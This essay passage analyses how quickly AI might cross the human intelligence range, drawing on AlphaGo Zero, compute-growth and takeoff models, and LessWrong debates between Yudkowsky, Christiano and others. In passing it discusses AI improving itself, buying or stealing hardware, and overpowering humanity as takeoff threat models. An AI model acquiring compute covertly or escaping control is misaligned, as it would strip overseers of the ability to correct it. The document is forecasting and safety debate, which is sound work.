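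Her reply was reasonable in 2015 but is weaker now. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that many of the basic ideas behind modern AI date from the 1950s and 1960s, but researchers lacked the hardware to use them. It estimates that training a current frontier model, which takes about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would have cost 70 million times the current world economy on the computers of 1946 and $12 billion on the best supercomputer of 2012. It now costs about $105 million. The transformer's advantage grows with model size, which is also consistent with hardware having been the constraint.

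So AI did have something like a rocket car with an almost empty tank, in that it had a working design that could be scaled up. Scaling it up took years and a great deal of money, though. The reader's suggestion is partly right where AI crosses the human range this way, and the crossing will be about as quick as the spending allows.

### Alexander's other explanations

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander objects that mutations explain why people vary but not why the variation should look large beside the difference between a mouse and a person. He considers three other theories.

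One explanation is that brains are built for other things. The brain solves hard equations in milliseconds when someone catches a ball, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations per second. Bad chess players may be running chess on something like that calculator, while masters have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power.

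This theory predicts a wide human range in chess and a narrow one in anything the brain evolved to do. Alexander rejects it because driving uses sight and movement, which the brain did evolve for, yet when he wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. Later evidence also counts against the theory. AI took only a few years to go from middling to expert in mathematics, which the brain did not evolve to do, but twenty years to match specialists at reading eye scans, a visual task.

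He also considers that AI may never be at a human level. A self-driving car judges distances and reacts better than a person but copes worse with ice or a stray animal, and the average of these abilities happens to fall within the human range. He accepts that this occurs but is surprised that it happens so often. A reader suggested that this is because people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, and not in tasks such as compiling spreadsheets.

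A useful refinement from the 2023 forum discussion is that an AI's results depend on the parts of a task it does best while it is far below people, but on the parts it does worst once it is near or above them, since those are what lose games. Progress therefore seems to slow inside the human range even if every separate ability improves steadily. A chimp and a person probably share many of the same weak points, so evolution may not have slowed in this way, and the short time it took to get from apes to people would be a poor guide to AI. Of these explanations, this one fits language models best, because they are much better at mathematics than at IQ tests.

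Alexander's last theory is that the naive picture is right and people are spread over an immense range. He imagines a zoological IQ on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far above the chimp, but the human range covers 150 points and the gap below it only 30. If AI took five years to reach the chimp and kept the same pace, it would need about 45 more years to reach Einstein.

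He compares this to whales. Two kinds of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do, because evolution could easily make whales larger. The same may be true of human intelligence.

Alexander argues that a wide human range may not reassure anyone who worries about a sudden leap. If evolution got so far beyond the chimp in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to increase once the right design exists. Progress could then be very fast both within the human range and above it, even if that range is wide.

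### Narrow on which scale?

The zoological IQ is made up, and real measures don't settle the matter. The *encephalization quotient* compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Alexander gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for people. The gap between mice and chimps is larger than the gap between chimps and people as a ratio (fivefold versus threefold), but smaller in points (2 versus 5).

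The human range is just as hard to measure. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of 1,000 people in abilities with a natural zero, such as running. The best were usually only two to three times as good as the worst. The gap between them spans about six standard deviations, the same as IQ 55 to 145, so by this measure people look much alike.

People look very different from one another on other measures. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, a third of the contestants scored zero and one person scored 100. The ratio of 100 to zero is not finite, even though all the contestants were good enough at mathematics to enter.

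The choice of scale is a more basic problem than the shortage of data. Suppose the chimp scores 0.5 on some scale of intelligence, the village idiot 1 and Einstein 1.1, and that scientific output grows as the 24th power of the score. Einstein then produces about ten times as much as the village idiot, and the chimp produces almost nothing. Yet the two humans are very close together on the intelligence scale, as in Yudkowsky's chart.

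Now suppose someone else measures intelligence by the output itself. The chimp is at about 0, the village idiot at 1 and Einstein at 10, far to the right, where Hofstadter wanted him. The minds and everything they do are the same, but the first scale has a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein and steep returns to intelligence, while this one has a large gap and flat returns. No experiment on these minds could show which scale is correct.

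An advocate can therefore keep the village idiot and Einstein close together on the chart whatever AI does, but their closeness then no longer predicts how quickly AI will cross the gap, because the gap has no fixed unit. Compute has a unit, and developers have to buy it, so it is the least arbitrary scale for a forecast. Measured in compute, the gap from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about six orders of magnitude, and the human range is somewhere between two and seven.

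## What a crossing in hours or days would require

Claim (d) is that AI will cross the human range in hours, days or weeks. Suppose the range is two OOMs wide, the narrow end of the usual band. Crossing it in a day would take a hundredfold increase in effective compute, which is a rate of 730 OOMs a year, about 600 times today's 1.18. Crossing it in a week would take about 90 times today's rate, and in a month about 20 times. If the range is four OOMs wide, these multiples double.

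New chips can't add computing power fast enough for a crossing in hours or days, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter takes about nine months to double. The improvement would have to come from existing chips or better software.

### Go in a day and a half

AI has crossed a human range in hours at least once. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Redwood Research estimated by eye from its learning curve that it rose from about 2,400 Elo at hour 15, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000 at hour 40, somewhat above the best human.

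The original paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, supports this reading. It reports that after 36 hours the program outperformed AlphaGo Lee, the version rated at 3,739 that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It also describes a game from hour 3 in which the program grabbed stones "much like a human beginner". So the program went from beginner to better than a champion in about 33 hours.

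The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, playing them one after another would have taken more than twelve years, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once.

Much of the program's strength also came from decisions that DeepMind made before its training run began. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 Elo, and that merging AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added about 600 more. They tuned the program's search with a network from a preliminary run. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) traces some of the underlying ideas, including learning Go by self-play, to the 1990s.

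Progress therefore looks much slower when measured over development time than over training time. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in October 2015, had a rating of 3,144. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, reached 5,185 after a second training run of 40 days with a larger network. That is a gain of about 1,000 points a year, while AlphaGo Zero's first run gained 1,600 points in 25 hours, roughly 550 times as fast. This ratio is coincidentally close to the factor of 600 needed for a one-day crossing.

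AlphaGo Zero also wasn't the first program to cross the human range in Go, because AlphaGo Lee had already beaten Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, wasn't the first either. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero reached superhuman play from scratch within 24 hours, but AI had first crossed the human range in chess years earlier, after half a century of work. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero show how fast AI can cross a range again once people know how to build a program that beats the best humans.

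### Why a model can appear above the range

Outsiders see finished programs, and a finished program may be far better than the last one they saw. Nobody outside DeepMind played against AlphaGo Zero at hour 15, for example. Silver and Hassabis's (2017) announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, charts the ratings of several Go programs. Crazy Stone, an older program, is at about 1,900 and AlphaGo Fan is at about 3,100, with no program between them. Someone who followed only those two programs would have seen AI skip the level of the thousandth-best human.

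This could happen with language models only if a lab released nothing while effective compute grew by the full width of the range. At today's rate, a range of two OOMs would take 1.7 years. Labs release models much more often than that, so the public has seen AI at many points in the range. A lab that kept its models secret could still surprise everyone else, but its own staff would have watched the crossing take 1.7 years.

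If a training run uses the same number of chips throughout, its compute grows in proportion to time, so the last two OOMs of compute take up the last 99% of the run. If a language model reaches Einstein's level at the end of a 90-day run, and the village idiot is two OOMs below, the crossing takes 89 of the 90 days. For the crossing to take only one day, the model would have to pass Einstein on about the first day and end the run almost two OOMs above him.

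DeepMind could do something like this in Go because it already knew how to get far above the human range. Language model developers increase training compute about fivefold a year, so each large run ends only a little above the one before.

These figures are rough, because a half-trained model isn't the same as a smaller finished one. Redwood Research warns that progress within a run can look misleadingly fast. AlphaGo Zero gained its 1,600 Elo points from less than three times as much compute, or about 3,800 points per tenfold increase in compute. Separately trained models in simpler board games gained only 220 to 500 points per tenfold increase.

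### Research that speeds itself up

Yudkowsky's forecast relied on a different mechanism, an AI that rewrites its own software. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he adds that such an AI might buy or steal access to far more hardware, and so improve quickly "without the need to build new chip factories first".

He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If they had all been released at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast, with the same 1.0006 average. The speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as how much each round adds.

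Davidson built a model for Open Philanthropy that quantifies AI's help with research. He puts the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them at four orders of magnitude. That is his best guess, and he finds anything from one to eight plausible.

Davidson first estimates how long four orders of magnitude (OOMs) of growth in effective compute would take if AI did none of the research. Effective compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year at first, then by 0.4 once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. This gives about eight years, or twelve with a more careful treatment of bottlenecks. When AI takes over a growing share of research and of the economy, the time falls from twelve years to five. He then runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the median is about three years.

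So AI's help makes progress a little more than twice as fast in this model, far short of 600 times. A tenth of the simulations take less than 0.8 years, and only one in a hundred takes less than 0.3 years, about four months. In most of the fastest ones, the gap is small and the developer uses only a small share of the world's chips when the period begins, so it can quickly add hardware by buying chips, rather than by stealing hardware as in Yudkowsky's argument.

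The model leaves out delays between developing an AI and deploying it, which probably makes it too fast. It also assumes that AI improves continuously as researchers put in more effort, which rules out sudden breakthroughs. Davidson allows for both in his own forecast and gives about a 3% chance that the whole period lasts 0.1 years, or five weeks.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a simpler version, in which AI crosses 3.5 OOMs of effective compute at 1.3 OOMs a year. Effective compute already grows by 1.18 OOMs a year, so his median of three years no longer requires much help from AI.

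Redwood Research expects AI to speed up progress far more once it does all of the research. Its median forecast is a gain of six OOMs of effective compute in the first year after full automation, or about five years of progress. At an even pace, AI would cross two OOMs in four months and four OOMs in eight.

But that year starts very late, at full automation. Redwood Research defines this as the point at which a company could take all but five or ten people off AI research and the research would slow by less than 5%. It guesses that each copy of the AI would then be about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher, and perhaps as good as the hundredth-best person in similar professions. Such an AI would already be near Einstein's end of the range in research. Most of the six orders of magnitude would take it beyond the human range, and they would shorten the crossing only in skills where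 it was still weak.

### How much AI speeds up research now

AI's research would shorten the whole crossing only if it sped up progress well before full automation. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, collect some of the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

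The 26% figure is a share of the work and doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If people still have to do the other 74% and AI can't make up for any of it, the work as a whole can go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

The limit is higher if more of one kind of research can partly make up for less of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a formula for it. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can rise by at most a factor of (1 − α)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>, where σ measures how well tasks substitute for each other. With the paper's central value of σ = 0.61, automating 26% of the tasks allows at most a 2.2-fold increase.

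By the same formula, a 600-fold increase in research output requires AI to do at least 92% of the tasks if σ is 0.61, and 99.8% if tasks can't substitute for each other at all. Even then, progress might not be 600 times as fast, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts.

Forecasts of the next few years don't come close to such a pace either. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, makes deliberately conservative assumptions. In most of its simulations, research output grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, and AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. That efficiency gain averages 0.3 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year over about nine years, similar to today's rate of algorithmic progress.

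In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI takes three to five years longer to automate all coding than in the group's previous model, largely because the forecasters now expect smaller speed-ups from AI before that point.

### After full automation

Once AI does all the research, the pace of progress depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* is above one, each doubling of efficiency adds enough researchers for the next to come sooner, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below one, progress slows.

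Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks, and AI would gain two OOMs in about two months.

Tadepalli's central estimate is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's simulations hold the number of chips and human researchers fixed, and progress accelerates without limit in 49% of them. A second condition, that AI learns to do new research tasks quickly enough, is easier to meet.

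The definition of *r* also determines how far software must improve before a one-day crossing becomes possible. If efficiency *S* rises as the *r*-th power of total research, and AI does research at a rate proportional to *S*, then the growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*<sup>1−1/r</sup>. Multiplying that growth rate by ten therefore requires *S* to rise by *r*/(*r* − 1) orders of magnitude. That is 2.1 orders of magnitude if *r* is 1.9, six if it is 1.2, and 15 if it is 1.07.

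To reach 600 times the original pace, software would have to improve by about six OOMs in the best of these cases, 17 in the middle one and more than 40 in the last. Nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible. Even six OOMs equals the human range as estimated from whole exams, and AI would have to make all of that improvement after matching the best AI researchers.

But under the same equation, each tenfold increase in pace takes a tenth as long as the one before. If the first takes 18 months, the second takes less than two months, the third about five days and the fourth 13 hours, and the pace becomes infinite after 20 months. So someone who accepts this equation without limits should eventually expect progress measured in days, but at levels far above Einstein.

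### Does the logarithm slow it down?

One objection is that ability grows only with the logarithm of compute. Yudkowsky described an early form of this objection in 2013 and called it an "intelligence fizzle". If an AI that puts in an amount of work *w* gains only log(*w*), then reinvesting the gain gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly more, and the improvements soon dwindle. He replied that human evolution didn't follow this pattern, since it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

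The version that circulates in 2026 uses IQ points. If each order of magnitude of effective compute is worth about 50 points, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 takes 18 orders of magnitude. Exponential growth in compute would then raise IQ only at a steady rate, and even a strong acceleration in compute may look mild on the IQ scale.

This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of an IQ in the thousands, but it doesn't lengthen the crossing. The width of the human range is already measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), which are logarithmic, so dividing a width of two OOMs by a growth rate in OOMs per year already accounts for the effect. Lengthening the resulting time again would count the effect twice.

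The logarithm doesn't stop an accelerating process either. If *r* is 1.9, the pace increases tenfold with every 2.1 OOMs, or about 105 IQ points. The first 105 points would take 18 months, the next 105 less than two months, and the 105 after that about five days. Ord (2026) proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm does too. The scale does matter for milder acceleration. For example, when compute grows as an exponential of an exponential, its logarithm grows only exponentially.

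The objection is strongest as a claim about *r*. In the fizzle, each round of research adds a little to the work an AI can do, but better software multiplies that work because each copy then needs less compute. Tadepalli's estimate of *r* is too close to one to settle whether this multiplication outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Some models include strongly diminishing returns and still have AI improving quickly. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, yet AI takes 18 months to get from automating coding to surpassing human scientists in every field. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) attributes the same figure, for almost the same two milestones, to the AI Futures Project, so the first paper isn't independent evidence for 18 months.

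### The length of each round

The clearest obstacle to a crossing in days is the time each round of improvement takes. Ord calls this the *generation time* and shows that growth can't become infinite unless it shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum, progress may still be very fast, but it eventually becomes roughly exponential.

The rounds differ greatly in length. It can take an AI only seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Improving the main training of the next model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

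Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If each new model has twice the effective compute of the last, a gain of two orders of magnitude takes almost seven generations, or about 20 months at three months each. To make the same gain in a day, a lab would have to finish a new generation about every three and a half hours.

Larger steps between generations would shorten the crossing. If each generation were a hundred times as good as the one before, one model could be at the village idiot's level and the next at Einstein's. Users would see a single jump, but the crossing would still take the three months between models.

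Developers may be able to avoid long training runs by further training an existing model or by using more efficient methods, which shorten the time needed to reach a given ability. Redwood Research's estimate of six orders of magnitude in a year is already based on the assumption that AI companies will shorten their runs to fit in enough generations. The compute needed for experiments may be another limit. Chan and colleagues report that, on the little data available, software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if this compute has to grow in proportion to the size of the largest training runs.

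| What has to be true | OOMs a year | 2 OOMs wide | 4 OOMs wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at today's rate | 1.18 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| AI helps double algorithmic progress while spending grows more slowly | 1.3 | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| AI does all AI research, and gains six OOMs in a year | 6 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Progress is ten times as fast as today | 11.8 | 2 months | 4 months |
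| Progress is about 600 times as fast as today | 730 | 1 day | 2 days |

A crossing in years needs nothing new. A crossing in months needs AI to take over nearly all AI research while it is still within the human range in other respects, and experiments and training runs must not slow progress much. A crossing in days also needs rounds of improvement that last hours, and software that can still improve by many orders of magnitude. That would probably take a kind of AI that doesn't depend on long training runs.

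Even then, AI would be unlikely to go from village idiot to Einstein in every skill within a day, because it would have to be an outstanding AI researcher before progress became that fast. It could make the jump in a single skill, though. An AI that did AI research better than anyone might still be worse than most people at something its developers had neglected, and might catch up within days.

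## How advocates and skeptics of fast takeoff read a crossing of a few years

In 2025 someone wrote on X that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein "was completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism", but that his peers had made a clear bet against him on this case and he had won it. He wrote that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

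His answer set off a long argument on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote that he had long thought of the chart as the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being "super wrong about how AI would go". As far as he knew, they had never publicly reckoned with the mistake. He welcomed the concession and wanted to know why Yudkowsky had made the mistake, what it changed in the rest of his views, and how long he now expected AI to take between levels.

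### Seven percent and a bet

Seven percent of 75 years is about five years. Yudkowsky didn't say which five years he meant. Counting back from 2025 gives 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, so he may have been granting his critics an early date for the village idiot before suggesting a later one. Either way, the crossing wasn't over in 2025, so the share was still growing. By December 2026, AI had spent 8% of its history in the human range counting from GPT-3, or 3% counting from GPT-4o.

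He calls this a share of the distance, but it is a share of the time. Measured in training compute, the human range takes up a share several times larger. Starting in 1950 also helps his case, because five years is almost 40% of the time since 2012, when neural networks began to win image contests. The figure is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI is moving slowly through the human range compared with its past progress. But Shlegeris's complaint was that Yudkowsky's school had expected something much faster.

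Yudkowsky didn't name the bet either, but it was most likely the one in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, which grew out of an exchange in November 2021. Yudkowsky had given AI more than twice the probability that Christiano did of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. When AI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

Christiano wrote that winning the bet would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credibility, so that someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If AI had failed to win gold, Christiano would have gained only about a tenth of a bit, because both men had thought failure likely. He added that neither of them had studied the question carefully and that onlookers could reasonably change their minds by less.

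Yudkowsky's forecast was good for its time. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the median public forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043 as late as July 2021. It moved to 2029 within a year and to 2026 by July 2024.

But the bet was about when AI would win gold. Neither man said when AI would reach the bottom of the human range, so neither predicted how long the crossing would take. If AI had matched the village idiot in 2010 and then needed fifteen years to win gold, Yudkowsky would still have won. His win shows that he was less surprised than Christiano by how early AI got good at contest mathematics. It is evidence about the width of the gap only if we also assume a date when AI reached the bottom of the range.

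Christiano had said in advance that if he lost the bet, he might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that progress was limited by engineering effort and social facts instead of by slow, smooth scaling. He also said that a surprise in theorem proving would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields with many competitors, because companies had invested little in theorem proving.

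Christiano had also made a bolder prediction, that AI had less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem on any of the four exams from 2022 to 2025. He expected gold medals to be a noisy measure because AI had four tries and might get an easy exam in one of them. In 2025 both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, so he was right about the hardest problem. He had said that a gold without the hardest problem would move him in the same direction as solving it, but somewhat less. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* therefore describes the outcome as not "super clear cut".

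The perfect scores of July 2026 came a year too late to count, but they suggest that the sixth problem was a smaller obstacle than Christiano had thought. Within twelve months, AI went from failing to solve it to solving every problem.

### Whether the essay was about time at all

Adam Scholl, an AI safety researcher, was puzzled by Shlegeris's complaint. He had read *My Childhood Role Model* as arguing that the differences in intelligence among people, or between people and animals, are weak evidence of how large such differences can be in principle. He asked what had happened in the last eight years to count against that.

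Shlegeris immediately agreed with Scholl about the essay, called his own reading sloppy, and said he only wished Yudkowsky had been clearer. He had taken the post on X as an admission about how long, hard or expensive it is to get from one level of ability to another. He suggested that Yudkowsky might have misread his own essay in the same way.

Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. Yudkowsky confirmed that his concession was about time, and that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". It hadn't occurred to him that the dispute was about the vastness of the space above Einstein.

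So Scholl is right about the essay, because no crossing time could refute its main claim. But he can't defend Yudkowsky's expectations the same way, because Yudkowsky says he expected a shorter crossing and was wrong. Critics can now cite that admission instead of the chart to show that the school of thought made an error about speed.

The defense also limits what advocates can claim. Another participant held that nothing in the diagram bears on how long AI will take to equal Einstein. If so, the speed of the crossing can neither confirm nor refute the diagram, and advocates can't cite the proofs of autumn 2026 in support of it.

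One defender tried another way to draw a testable claim from the essay. He argued that today's AI models are very alike in architecture and training, and differ mostly by what he called tweaks and special sauce. He therefore roughly compared Meta's Llama 4 to the village idiot, OpenAI's GPT-5 to Einstein, and a small open model with four billion parameters to the chimp. He thought Hanson would have been quite surprised in 2008 to learn how similar and unspecialized the leading models would be.

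That seems a fair point in the essay's favor, but it is about design. It doesn't show how much compute or how many years separate two models of similar design, and a crossing time depends on those gaps.

The same defender used the chart to make a bolder prediction, that the chips, energy and lines of code behind the best models of 2025 are already enough to train and run a superintelligence. People who extrapolate from scaling expect further progress to need more chips. As evidence, the defender noted that developers can now train a model as good as the original GPT-4 with far fewer resources than OpenAI used. This shows that the first models at any level are wasteful, but not that the waste is large enough for his prediction to hold. Nobody will know that until someone has built a superintelligence and can work out how few resources would have been enough.

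### Weeks against years

Skeptics relied on Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast of "weeks or hours" rather than on the chart. One quoted it and remarked that a few years is much slower. He also recalled Scott Alexander's description of a hard takeoff, in which a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. He thought that people who have only recently joined the debate miss how fast the original forecasts were.

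AI has since met one of Alexander's conditions, but without the leap that was supposed to come with it. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, when language models had been well past the level of a cow for years, and no one has started on the ring.

In 2025 a defender replied that it was too soon to speak of a mistake. He wrote that the best available language model barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems had won Olympiad gold. He thought AI might reach Einstein's level "within a couple years", and that people would then say the image had aged very well. He was about right for mathematics, since the Riemann hypothesis was settled just under two years after December 2024. The crossing in general ability is still under way.

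Another defender said he would call the climb from the village idiot to beyond Einstein "damn close to a vertical curve" even if it took another slump in AI research, two theoretical breakthroughs and ten more years.

A participant who had once worked at MIRI accepted that ten years is short on a cosmic scale. But he had understood Yudkowsky at the time to be making a much stronger claim, that AI would go from almost useless for intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. He said many of the predictions people around MIRI made in those years only make sense to someone who believes the stronger claim.

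This is the skeptics' best argument, because it shifts the dispute from the meaning of "fast" to the consequences of speed. Alexander had described some of these consequences in his discussion of the cow. If AI "saunters lazily" through the human range, he wrote, the world will probably end up with many AIs of roughly equal ability, which people can adjust until they cooperate. The main worry is then who controls them. In a hard takeoff, people have no time to make adjustments, and the first AI has no rivals.

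The number of rivals has so far fit the slow-takeoff account better. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced the same Olympiad score within days of each other, and a year later two Chinese companies had perfect scores. It is much less clear that people can adjust such systems until the systems cooperate, and a crossing time doesn't settle that.

The defenders have a better case if they argue about danger instead of the shape of a curve. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that his core argument would survive a FOOM of two years. Alexander makes a similar point in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* by comparing takeoff to the face of Mount Everest. The face is gradual and continuous, since any two points a millimeter apart are at nearly the same height, but nobody would want to ski down it. A three-year crossing may be slow enough for several companies to keep pace with one another and still too fast for governments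 to respond.

Still, it matters what the defenders predicted and when. A forecaster who expects the crossing to take a few weeks should plan for a secret project and no warning, while one who expects a few years should plan for regulation, public alarm and competition among companies. Someone who planned for a few weeks can't count a three-year crossing as a success just because three years is short compared with history.

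One participant who looked back over the debates between Yudkowsky and Christiano provisionally judged Christiano mildly ahead, because he had expected more revenue and investment before general AI arrived and a smoother rise in coding ability. The participant credited Yudkowsky with the Olympiad bet, but found grading hard, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

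### Whether language models are the wrong test

Some advocates accept that language models have spent years in the human range but deny that this counts against the chart. Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, says that language models quickly reached roughly human level because developers trained them to emulate people. Anyone can scrape the internet for data to imitate a dull person, but data to imitate a brilliant one is very hard to get. In his view, progress slowed once models had learned what the average text could teach them, because good examples were scarce and not because dull and brilliant minds are far apart.

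On this view, the old forecast was about another kind of AI, one that goes from random settings through human level to superintelligence in a single training run. Ruthenis still expects progress much like the chart's once such an AI exists. Yudkowsky would then have failed to foresee the quirks of imitation, a mistake Ruthenis considers fairly minor.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, answered that he could find no slowdown. One common measure, the length of the tasks a model can finish, based on how long they take a person, rose steadily before and after GPT-4, and if anything rose faster afterward. He said performance on most measures rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, as long as developers use the compute well.

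Ruthenis replied that this was the wrong comparison. He argued that a single training run takes a model from nothing to roughly human level in months without anyone needing a new idea, while every step beyond that needs new research by people. A third participant thought the two men agreed about the facts but were judging suddenness over different time spans.

That is probably true of their exchange, but later events bear on it. Training on human text can't have given Claude or OpenAI's models a proof that no human had found, so AI has surpassed the best human examples in mathematics. It did so while still being a language model, and without a long stall. Ruthenis could reply that he had said reinforcement learning, which made much of this possible, is less efficient and less general than imitation. Slow progress on IQ tests alongside rapid progress on theorems fits the claim that it is less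 general, but the claim that it is less efficient looks weaker than it did in 2025.

A related defense is that language models make up for mediocre intelligence with a huge amount of knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve problems. The participant who proposed this called it "a hack" and said people still need far fewer examples to learn something. If performance rises more slowly with knowledge than with intelligence, AI that advances by gaining knowledge will cross the human range slowly, even though small differences between brains separate a genius from an idiot.

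He wasn't sure of it, and wondered whether intelligence might simply be knowledge of how to solve problems. Another participant encouraged the doubt. In experiments comparing human infants with chimpanzees, the infants stand out more for copying others, even in pointless steps, than for general problem-solving. People also find it hard to carry skill from one field into a distant one, and some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own subject. This evidence suggests that the single core of intelligence the chart depends on may not exist.

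The first side replied that a person who plays 1,000 games of chess or Go improves far more than an AI that plays 1,000, which looks like a real gap in the ability to learn. But an AI can easily play huge numbers of games against itself, so researchers have had little reason to make it learn from fewer. Game-playing networks are also about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are some ten to a hundred times smaller than a brain, and larger networks generally need fewer examples. The comparison therefore mixes a difference in kind between human and AI learners with a large difference in their size.

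Byrnes has the most developed version of the wrong-test defense. He expects a future kind of AI that learns as the brain does, with little imitation. He thinks getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, which a team of thirty could do within a year. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

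Byrnes argues, roughly, that the brain's way of learning has a fairly simple core. In his view, an AI without human examples to copy must learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and by the time it can do anything that language models can't, its designers have solved nearly all of the problem. If they then get stuck on details, they can consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. Progress after that point would be slow only if something held the AI back from superintelligence while letting it do impressive things, and Byrnes can't see what that would be.

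He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. His examples of inventions that could have come years earlier include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

Greenblatt replied that a weaker version of the new approach will come first, because researchers will try it before they have found the most efficient form. They will probably also combine it with language models, which would smooth the transition. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick results either. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing them still took many years of research.

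He also said that the need for compute could hold such an AI back. Its first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning to match the best experts, and researchers would have to reduce that factor. Removing it entirely would take about six years if algorithms improved threefold a year, or three years if they improved tenfold. Developers could reach expert level sooner by buying more chips or by using the data centers they had built for language models.

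By one estimate, the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or about 10<sup>24</sup> in thirty years. The factor of 1,000 brings that to 10<sup>27</sup>, twice the compute of the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. Estimates for the brain vary widely, but a first version of that size would be a project for a leading company. Greenblatt expects such a company to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

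He then estimated from the training curve of AlphaZero's predecessor that, for AlphaZero, going from a skilled player to one far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. At today's growth in effective compute, that would take 1.3 to 2.1 years. At the slower rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM that Redwood Research expects for AI in general, the same climb of 5.5 SDs would take 4.6 OOMs, or almost four years.

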